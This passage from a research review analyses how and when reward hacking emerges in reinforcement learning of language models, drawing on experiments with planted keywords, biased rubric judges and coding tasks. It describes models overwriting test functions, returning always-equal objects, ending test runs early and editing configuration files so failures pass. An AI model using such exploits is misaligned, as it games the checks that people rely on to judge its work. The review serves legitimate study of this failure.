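For exploits, the all-or-nothing score is often part of the task rather than the researcher's choice. Code that almost passes the verifier's tests earns nothing, and a model that corrupts the files of a chess game does not win it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that, for abilities in general, a score has to be judged by how well it reflects mastery of the task as well as by its mathematical form. Training also responds to completed exploits. In the ten-step example, an agent with a success rate of 0.5 per step gets a reward from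 the exploit about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a rate of 0.9 gets it more than once in three. The smooth improvement in the steps is therefore useful as a warning, but the rise in completed hacks is still real.

### Jumps in single runs and trends across many

Performance in a single run can also jump while the probability of a jump changes gradually. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of different sizes to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points for each size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of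 error, so they were not a product of scoring by accuracy.

They also found a real threshold below which no model succeeded. A group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high and missed the smaller models that had already learned the skill.

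If reward hacking works in the same way, a chart with one run per size will often show a clean jump where there is none. Suppose the chance that a run ends up hacking is 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent at four successive sizes. One run at each size would show a single switch from honest to hacking, with no reversals, about 74 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues treat the onset of hacking as a probability distribution because they found that repeated runs of the same training recipe can start hacking at different times.

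### What would separate a jump from a steep slope

Pan and colleagues' size sweeps cannot settle whether the change is gradual or sudden. Their detection benchmark has 13 policies for the COVID proxy and 23 for the speed proxy on the ramp. Even if the 13 COVID policies all had different sizes, spaced evenly on a log scale over a 100-fold to 10,000-fold range, each would have about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many parameters as the one before. A hack rate that climbed from 10 to 90 percent within one such interval would look the same as an instant switch. The benchmark also leaves out every policy that the labeller found ambiguous, and policies partway through the change are the most likely to be ambiguous. Leaving them out was reasonable for a test of detectors, but it makes the benchmark a poor source for judging the shape of the change.

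Better data would come from testing more agent sizes near the suspected threshold, with at least 20 runs at each. With 20 runs, the standard error on a hacking share of 50 percent is about 11 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a share that rises through 30 and 70 percent from one that jumps from 0 to 100. Researchers should record how far each attempt got through the exploit as well as whether it finished, and make agents below the threshold use the exploit to measure its proxy reward.

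The same question arises within a single run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the onset in each run under 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most frequent date. Each pair has one threshold for the gap between proxy and true reward and one for how common the shortcut is. The spread of the 12 dates also indicates how gradual the change was, because a slower change would put them further apart.

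The most demanding test is the one Gao and colleagues applied to best-of-n sampling. Researchers could fit a curve to agents below the suspected threshold, publish its prediction for larger agents, and only then train them. If a smooth curve predicted the onset, that would be strong evidence for gradual change. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since the researchers might have measured the wrong quantity.

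## The case that training conditions decide the onset

Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded behaviour more common, whether or not the agent becomes more skilled. If a language model occasionally produces an exploit before training, and the exploit earns more reward than the model's other responses, each update makes the exploit a little more frequent until it dominates. On this view, the onset depends on how often the exploit appears at the start, how much reward honest work earns and how long training lasts. The hack rate can rise sharply halfway through a run without a jump in capability, because the model could already carry out the exploit when training began.

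### Why steady amplification looks sudden

In the simplest version, every update multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor. The odds are the probability of using the exploit divided by the probability of not using it, so a hack rate of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. Write p for the baseline frequency, h for the hack rate after t updates and e^s for the factor. Then

h/(1 − h) = e^(st) × p/(1 − p).

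The hack rate follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 100 percent. It reaches one half when both sides equal 1, which gives

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / s.

A constant factor could come from an update that multiplies the probability of every response containing the exploit by a, multiplies the probability of every other response by b, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the odds of the exploit, which change by a factor of a/b. Biologists use the same arithmetic, called replicator dynamics, for gene variants spreading through a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like" equations, with random noise added, for competing responses in language models trained with verifiable rewards.

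Suppose each update multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.25. An exploit with a baseline frequency of 10 percent reaches half of all responses after about 10 updates, one with a baseline of 1 percent after about 21, and one with a baseline of one in a million after about 62. Making the exploit 100,000 times rarer delays the onset by only 52 updates. In the one-in-a-million run, a researcher who read 100 responses would probably find at most one exploit at update 40 and about 98 at update 80, even though the log-odds would have risen linearly throughout.

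### How real update rules differ

The constant factor is an assumption about the update rule that common algorithms do not satisfy. In a toy policy with one adjustable number, the logarithm of the odds of using the exploit, plain gradient ascent on the average reward changes that number in proportion to h(1 − h), because a rare exploit gives the algorithm few examples to learn from. For small p, the time to reach one half is then roughly proportional to 1/p, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

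Many recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage, which sets how far the update raises or lowers the probability of that response. If the exploit is the only thing that makes rewards differ within a group, the standard deviation is proportional to √(h(1 − h)), and dividing by it removes part of the slowdown. The time to one half becomes

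t = (2/k) × (√((1 − p)/p) − √(p/(1 − p))),

where k measures the size of the updates. An exploit a hundred times rarer takes about ten times as long. The three rules therefore agree that rarer exploits take longer, but disagree greatly about how much longer.

### A planted keyword

The best data for comparing them come from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company, which hosts reinforcement-learning runs for researchers, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for 100 steps with a batch of 128 responses at each step. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned an extra reward if a story contained a particular word. No prompt mentioned the word or the reward. Each run rewarded a different word, and a program could check with certainty whether a story contained it.

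| Rewarded word | Baseline frequency | Expected responses per batch with the word | Steps to 50% | Steps divided by log odds | Steps divided by square-root expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Over 100 | Over 15 | About 2.0 |

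If the odds grew by a constant factor, the number in the fifth column would be the same for every word. It is about 4.4 for the two more common words, about 8 for ocean and copper, and over 15 for Tuesday, which had reached 47.7 percent at step 100. The logistic model therefore works for words with a baseline above 1 percent and fails for rarer words, which appear in less than one response per batch on average. The values in the last column, which tests the square-root formula, vary by a factor of 1.7 with no clear trend. The square-root formula therefore describes these five runs better, although Prime Intellect does not state whether its algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

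The logistic model, using 4.4 steps per unit of log odds, puts copper's onset at step 25, but the actual onset came 20 steps later. Waiting for the word to first appear would explain only about three of those steps on average, because copper would appear in about a third of batches at its baseline frequency. Most of the delay must come from slow growth while the word was still rare.

The baseline frequencies are rough estimates. All the published ones, including 83.59 percent for "whisper", are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted the words in 640 responses, or five batches. If so, Tuesday appeared in one response, copper in two and ocean in three. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true frequency of about 0.004 to 0.9 percent, so even the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. Prime Intellect says the relationship between baseline and speed flattens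 below 1 percent. That fits the one-step gap between ocean and copper, but not the gap of more than 55 steps between copper and Tuesday.

The company also concluded that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. But at its starting frequency, the rarest word it tested would have appeared about 20 times in the run's 12,800 responses. An exploit with a baseline of one in a million would have had about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all. Rarity therefore does protect a short run, but less so as the number of sampled responses grows.

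In a separate experiment, where the hidden word was "silver", Prime Intellect divided the runs into a long period with the hack rate near zero, a rise to about 50 percent over roughly 20 steps, and saturation. The variance of the hidden reward within a group of responses peaked within two steps of the word appearing in half of responses. A reward that is either 0 or 1 has variance h(1 − h), where h is the hack rate, so its variance is always highest when h is one half. The company treats the peak as the mechanism of the takeover, but it shows only that the hack rate is crossing 50 percent and gives no advance notice.

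### Competition from honest work

The formulas above leave out the reward that a model can earn honestly. Prime Intellect varied that reward in the "silver" experiments, where the model wrote short texts that had to follow explicit rules, such as using exactly five sentences or no commas. The training reward was a weighted average of a visible score for following the rules and the hidden reward for the word. The researchers kept the prompts the same and changed how the rules counted towards the visible score.

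| Visible score | Its course during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for passing every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Credit for passing any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

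The exploit spread fastest when the visible score could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the model already had full marks. Since the prompts were identical, "silver" had the same baseline frequency in all five settings, so the twofold difference between settings must come from different growth rates or from chance.

Under GRPO, the choice of task could slow the learning of an exploit. Suppose one response in a group of 16 contains the exploit and earns an extra 0.5. If all 16 have the same visible score, the exploit's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whatever the size of the bonus. If the visible scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the exploit's average advantage falls to about 1.7, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now larger. Visible scores vary more on a moderately difficult task than on one that every response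 passes or every response fails.

Prime Intellect recommends tasks of moderate difficulty for this reason, but there is little evidence that any one level of difficulty is best. The two settings in which the visible score could improve differ by 19 steps, while averaging over all rules beat giving full marks for any one rule by only 7. In an experiment on prompts, a run that appears to have used the same set-up as the 58-step run crossed one half at step 64. Repeated runs of each setting would show how much of the variation in the table is noise.

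Attempts to block the exploit sometimes hastened it. Hacking increased when the researchers banned words containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver", though the ban also made the visible score harder to raise. In another test, an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours brought the onset forward from step 64 to step 41. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, even in an instruction to avoid them. If so, the instruction raised the word's baseline frequency. Counting how often "silver" appears in the untrained model's responses with and without the instruction would test this directly.

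Exploits that tamper with a grading program respond to honest reward in a similar way. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on medium and hard programming problems. A response earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt told them to.

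Both models tried to overwrite the tests from the first step, but they mostly wrote new tests that their own solutions failed. Between about steps 10 and 25 they tried to solve the problems honestly, but mostly failed because the problems were too hard for them. After about step 25 they went back to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. On held-out problems where tampering was still possible, the trained Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 percent of the time and Llama 78.9 percent.

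The baseline frequency of "overwriting the tests" would have been a poor predictor of this onset. That behaviour was common from the start and became rarer because most versions of it earned no reward. The version that did was rare. Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts taught the models what a passing output looks like, which led them to the better hack. A simpler possibility is that print-statement tests were present at a low rate all along and took 25 steps to be amplified. Counting them in the early steps would distinguish the two explanations.

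Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of reward from honest solutions caused the return to hacking. They limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 of the 256 responses. Under tighter limits, both models spent less time solving problems honestly and returned to hacking sooner. Because the limit leaves the starting model, the problems and the loophole unchanged, this is the most direct evidence that reward conditions alone can shift the onset of hacking.

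Reducing the reward for an exploit can also change the hack rate abruptly. Wu and Tang found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from sentences about doing a job properly. They then cut the reward of responses that scored above their group's average on it. Raising the strength of this penalty from 1 to 2 lowered Phi-4-mini's final hack rate from 84.0 to 24.9 percent, and stronger penalties changed little. The steep drop thus occurs between two values of a setting that the researchers choose.

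### Exploits that travel with good answers

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so developers use a second language model as a judge, which scores responses against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that plant a known bias in such a judge. The proxy reward was the judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, which was a set of particular words, a blessing phrase, praise of the response itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each of the four biases on instruction-following tasks and on health questions.

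Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. The researchers explain much of this range by how the feature relates to success early in training. For the first 60 steps, they computed an odds ratio, which is the odds of the feature among successful responses divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in successful responses.

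| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Only the last row is out of order, and within each task the order is perfect. With three settings per task, perfect order in both would occur by chance one time in 36. The four features probably differ in how often the untrained model shows them, which might account for part of the pattern. The researchers suggest that the other two settings, blessing phrases on instructions and layout on health questions, showed no hacking because the untrained model rarely shows those features.

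A feature that accompanies good answers gains from two sources, the planted bonus and the reward for the good answers themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. If an update multiplies the probability of each response by a weight w, the average level of a trait z across responses changes by

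Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where the bars denote averages. When z is 1 for responses that contain an exploit and 0 for the rest, this reduces to the replicator arithmetic above. The equation also covers traits that earn nothing. In a small simulated policy, the paper finds that traits correlated with reward spread and negatively correlated ones decline. Prime Intellect saw the same thing in its forest stories, where rewarding "Tuesday" raised the frequency of "iron" by 20 percentage points and of "river" by 10. The model seems to have switched to a kind of story in which a weekday made sense.

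The speed of hacking after the onset seems to have depended instead on how reliably the untrained model could produce the feature on request. In five of the six settings, the feature spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring responses. When asked outright for each feature, the untrained model produced the layout 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time.

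In log odds, the layout progressed by about 0.004 per step, compared with about 0.23 for Prime Intellect's more common words, so no single growth factor applies across experiments. The layout took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, which the researchers interpret as a limit set by how hard the layout is to write. GRPO may be partly responsible, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can hide the size of a bonus.

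### Chance and variety in training

When an exploit is rare, chance determines how soon the model receives enough reward to learn it. At a baseline of 1 in 640, about one run in seven would contain no example of the exploit in its first ten steps of 128 responses, while others would contain four or five. At a baseline of 8 percent, every run would contain about a hundred. Onset times should therefore vary most for the rarest exploits, and the regular timing that Wu and Tang found across seeds may be partly due to how often their models tampered with the tests from the start.

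Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gives an extreme example of how training runs can diverge. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Half of the runs used one wording to request the number, and half used another. One trained model professed love for the universe, another wrote strings of hyphenated words, and a third raised its own reward by announcing that its draft deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and a self-chosen reward leaves a model much freer than a fixed test does. Still, it shows that the same starting model and prompts can lead to an exploit in some runs and to something else in others.

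In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes, in measurable quantities, the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it on several training pipelines and models.

The variety of training tasks may also affect which strategy wins. *Physics of RL*, a post that builds a toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and then does it.

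The growth formula shows how this could happen, using invented numbers. Suppose that each environment has its own exploit with a baseline of 1 percent, that a general reward-seeking strategy has a baseline of 0.01 percent, and that each update multiplies the odds of whatever it rewards by 1.25. After 30 updates in a single environment, the local exploit makes up about 88 percent of responses and the general strategy under 1 percent. If the 30 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each local exploit is rewarded in only three of them and reaches about 2 percent. The general strategy is rewarded in all 30 and reaches about 7 percent, despite starting a hundred times rarer. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety offsets a lower starting probability for the general strategy, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight when variety and starting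 probability are both on logarithmic scales.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model might consider rigging its tests, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. A rise in reward-seeking may therefore leave the hack rate unchanged until the model meets a loophole it expects to get away with exploiting.

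### Where capability enters

Capability can move the onset in two opposite directions. A more capable model may produce a working exploit more often before training, which raises p, and a more capable model also solves more tasks honestly, which reduces what it gains by cheating. To include both, let the growth rate s be proportional to the difference between the exploit's success rate and the honest success rate, so that

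t = ln((1 − p)/p) / (c × (exploit success − honest success)),

where c is a constant that depends on the training settings. The table uses invented numbers, with c = 0.25.

| Model | Baseline frequency | Exploit success | Honest success | Updates to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.0001% | 10% | 5% | 1,105 |
| Weak | 0.01% | 50% | 10% | 92 |
| Strong | 1% | 90% | 50% | 46 |
| Strongest | 5% | 95% | 90% | 236 |

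In a run of 200 updates, the weakest and strongest of the four models stay honest, and the middle two hack. A chart of final hack rate against capability would jump up and then down, even though each input only rises or only falls as capability increases. Running the same models for 1,200 updates, or giving the strongest one harder problems, would remove the drop. The table holds the success rates fixed, but real training raises them, so actual onsets could come earlier or later than the formula implies.

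In Wu and Tang's experiments, a model's ability to solve problems honestly appeared to affect whether it hacked. After training without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2 percent of held-out problems and Llama solved 6.8 percent. When the researchers replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly to the end of the run, while Llama still returned to hacking. The two models differ in more than skill, but the result is consistent with honest reward competing with the reward from hacking.

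Size alone had little effect in the few comparisons available. In Prime Intellect's prompt experiment, Llama 3.2 crossed one half at step 64 with 1 billion parameters and at step 66 with 3 billion. The company interprets the delay as a sign that the larger model had more room to improve on the visible task, but two steps is well within the variation that its other runs suggest. The larger model was 12 steps slower under the instruction about metals. Under a prompt that permitted optimizing for scoring patterns, the smaller model hacked at step 51, while the larger one did not hack within 100 steps. Wu and Tang trained Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters with the test-overwriting loophole, and these ended with hack rates of 79.0 and 75.2 percent, respectively.

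What a model learned before reinforcement learning may matter more than its size. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training most strengthens the behaviours a model already favours. Examples of cheating in the earlier training data could raise an exploit's baseline frequency in a model of any size.

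These experiments are weak evidence about exploits that demand skill, because they used exploits that every model in the comparison could already carry out. Any language model can write "silver", and a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a test with a print statement. But if a model cannot rewrite the files of a chess program, p for that exploit is effectively zero, the formula gives an infinite waiting time, and changing the difficulty of the honest task makes no difference. Training conditions can decide when an exploit takes over only once the model is capable enough to produce it at least occasionally.

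## Training small and large language models on the same hackable tasks

The most direct way to look for a size threshold in language models is to give models of different sizes the same tasks, loopholes and amount of reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues did this with coding models and found little hacking in the smallest but a lot in the larger ones. They also followed one model closely through training to see what changed before it began to hack.

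### What came before hacking in one model

That model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 3,200 competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a submission passed in an incomplete test program, and the true reward was the share it passed in a complete one. The incomplete program had three loopholes. A submission could return the always-equal object described earlier, end the test program early with a success signal, or add a configuration file that changes how the program reports failures. The model saw only the problem statement, so it had to find the loopholes itself. A submission counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and less than 0.1 on the true reward.

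The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. During this decline, a growing share of submissions passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. The hack rate climbed over the last sixty steps.

To look for earlier changes, Beigi and colleagues saved copies of the model during training, showed each copy a set of solutions, and asked it whether a solution was correct, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether there was some way it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt.

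| Ability | Onset in the model's answers (step) | Onset in its activations (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution could pass | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, some 60 steps after the last of these.

Graders gave credit for judging correctness when the model reached a clear, well-argued verdict, whether or not the verdict was right, so the early date for this skill does not show early accuracy. At step 40, when the model reasoned about hacked solutions, it defended them as correct 82 percent of the time and admitted that they were wrong 11 percent. By step 200 the figures were 14 and 74 percent. At least for hacks, the model learned to give firm verdicts well before it learned to give accurate ones. In one example from step 40, it submitted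 the always-equal object itself and reasoned that this was a valid answer. Some hacks therefore came before the model understood that they were hacks, as one would expect if training was amplifying an exploit that the model had first produced by accident.

Beigi and colleagues combined the grades into one score, the share of hacked solutions for which the model's answers to all three questions earned at least 4. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could. Among 200 saved copies from before the onset, those with a hack rate under 5 percent but a high score had an average hack rate of 37 percent 20 steps later. Copies with a hack rate of 15 to 30 percent but a low score averaged 25 percent after the same interval.

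The length of the warning depends on the threshold. Hacking was about 20 steps away at a score of 0.55 and more than 60 steps away at 0.15, but a model that has not learned to hack also scores about 0.15, so an alarm at that level would often be false. The questions also hint to the model that a solution might fool the tests, so the score measures what the model can explain when prompted. About a third of the exploit explanations the model gave in response did not appear in its own reasoning during training.

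The model kept its ability to hack after it had mostly stopped hacking. At about step 180, with the hack rate near 40 percent, the researchers made copies of the model and trained each on a different reward. Under the true reward, hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while the score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Some of that speed probably came from a higher starting rate, since 3 percent of responses still contained a hack. In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Hacking shifted to the third, and the model could explain that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it used it often.

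They also removed the activation patterns linked to the three abilities. The hack rate dropped by 26 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary programming questions barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. This is evidence that the abilities contribute to hacking. But partly correct solutions also became rarer and plain failures more common, so the removal is not a remedy. Across saved copies, the score rose with the share of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming (R² of 0.77), though both were rising over training.

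### A threshold drawn through three sizes

Beigi and colleagues then repeated the training with models of other sizes from the same family, keeping the tasks, reward and training budget unchanged.

| Parameters | Combined score at the end | Final hack rate | Log odds of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% | −2.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% | −0.1 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% | +0.6 |

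They call this a threshold-like pattern. They also list a 32-billion-parameter model in the size comparison but report no result for it, so the study doesn't show whether hacking keeps rising, levels off or falls above 14 billion parameters.

Three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady increase in the hack rate. If the hack rate followed a smooth S-shaped curve, its log odds would rise by about the same amount each time the model doubled in size. The observed rise is roughly constant, at about 1.1 per doubling between the first two models and 0.7 between the last two. A smooth curve through the first two points would put a 3-billion-parameter model at a hack rate of about 20 percent, while a sharp threshold at, say, 5 billion parameters would leave it near 8 percent. Training a 3-billion-parameter model would take little compute and help distinguish the two.

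The fixed training budget could also have made a modest delay look like a threshold, since even the 14-billion-parameter model began sustained hacking only late in its run. Beigi and colleagues describe the smallest model's score as its value at convergence, which suggests the score had stopped changing, but they do not report a longer run.

The size sweep may also have mixed base models, which have learned only to predict text, with models tuned to follow instructions. Elsewhere in the paper, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.62 and the instruction-tuned version 0.74. The 7-billion figure in the sweep is also 0.62, while the 14-billion figure nearly matches that of the instruction-tuned model in the main experiment. If the sweep did mix the two kinds, part of the difference between those two sizes comes from instruction tuning.

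At 7 to 8 billion parameters, base models from three families (Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3) all ended with hack rates of 45 to 50 percent. Size looks like the better predictor in that comparison. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had the highest score of any model in these comparisons, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 48 percent. A warning level set using the Qwen models would have overstated how much it would hack.

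### Small models that hack and larger ones that do not

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on a simpler task. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives a problem file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It can write a correct expression, change the problem to one it can solve, or change the test to accept anything. The model earns the proxy reward if its solution passes the returned test. Because the original problem is arithmetic, the researchers could compute the true reward exactly.

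They trained eight widely available models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. Size does not explain which models hacked. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter one hacked and the 7-billion-parameter one did not, while the reverse was true of the coding models.

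The researchers then changed what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do when they train one model on another's output. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted, usually after failing to find an answer. After fine-tuning on this set, the models still almost never hacked. But after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both hacked more than 96 percent of the time in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacked examples and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems.

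The examples also influenced which exploit a model chose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach.

The contaminated examples affected larger models more, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly hacked at all. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20 percent of the time, well below the two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The comparison is also uneven, because Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the models with up to 4 billion parameters but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the larger ones.

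A further experiment suggests that the small models resisted hacking mostly because of their training data. The researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks. With 5 percent hacks, Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80 percent of the time, although it had now seen only 100 hacked examples. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B hacked about 19 and 40 percent of the time, and 45 to 52 percent with larger shares of hacks. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that small models need a higher concentration of hacks. Another possible reason is that the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, about 1,900 instead of 15,400, which may have left the models worse at the game and given them more to gain by cheating.

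Training history explains the order of these models better than size does, though it doesn't explain Llama-3.1-8B. The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3 percent before training to 38 percent after, mostly through answers written to fit the visible tests.

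### Planted knowledge and model families

Two other groups trained models on synthetic documents about the testing software before reinforcement learning, to give them the knowledge needed for the three exploits in Beigi and colleagues' tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used this method on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all four learned to hack. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the tests early, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also ended the tests early, but it started later and did so less often. The Qwen models also wrote answers to fit particular test cases, which Hu and colleagues did not count as one of the three exploits, so the measured rates understate how much those models cheated. Because Llama learned to hack here, its resistance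 in the Countdown experiments was evidently not a fixed property of the model.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a wider range of sizes in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion. They trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents and then with reinforcement learning on hackable programming tasks, doing this twice with different random seeds. Both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did, so hacking depended on model family rather than size in this experiment.

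The GPT-OSS models were able to hack. When the researchers described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. However, the Olmo models had not yet been trained as assistants, while the GPT-OSS models had been through OpenAI's full training process, including whatever safety training that involved. The difference between the two families may therefore partly reflect how far along in training the models already were.

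EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got a different impression of the same OpenAI models. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a hint in the problem description. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the faulty reward and the secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and part of that gap came from honest but buggy programs that passed weak tests.

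The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 billion both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems and Qwen 3 less than 5 percent, so the smaller model was far more inclined to hack even though the two were about equally able to. This inclination seems to depend on the kind of earlier training, since GPT-OSS resisted hacking after Golechha and colleagues trained it on documents that described exploits but hacked readily after EleutherAI trained it on worked examples.

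Qwen 3's reluctance to hack could also be changed. EleutherAI later trained Qwen3-8B on the institute's documents and about 3,000 more describing its own exploits. When prompted to hack, before any reinforcement learning, the retrained model used an exploit in 2.1 percent of attempts, against 0.9 percent for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, according to the model's documentation, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*. It also solved fewer problems honestly, 7.9 percent against 15.3. Reinforcement learning brought the retrained model to near-total hacking within tens of steps when the tasks allowed its favoured exploits, but not when few of them did. After training on the documents, the model made more use of three kinds of exploit it had already used, but did not take up the more obscure kinds they also described.

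### Exploits that any size can find

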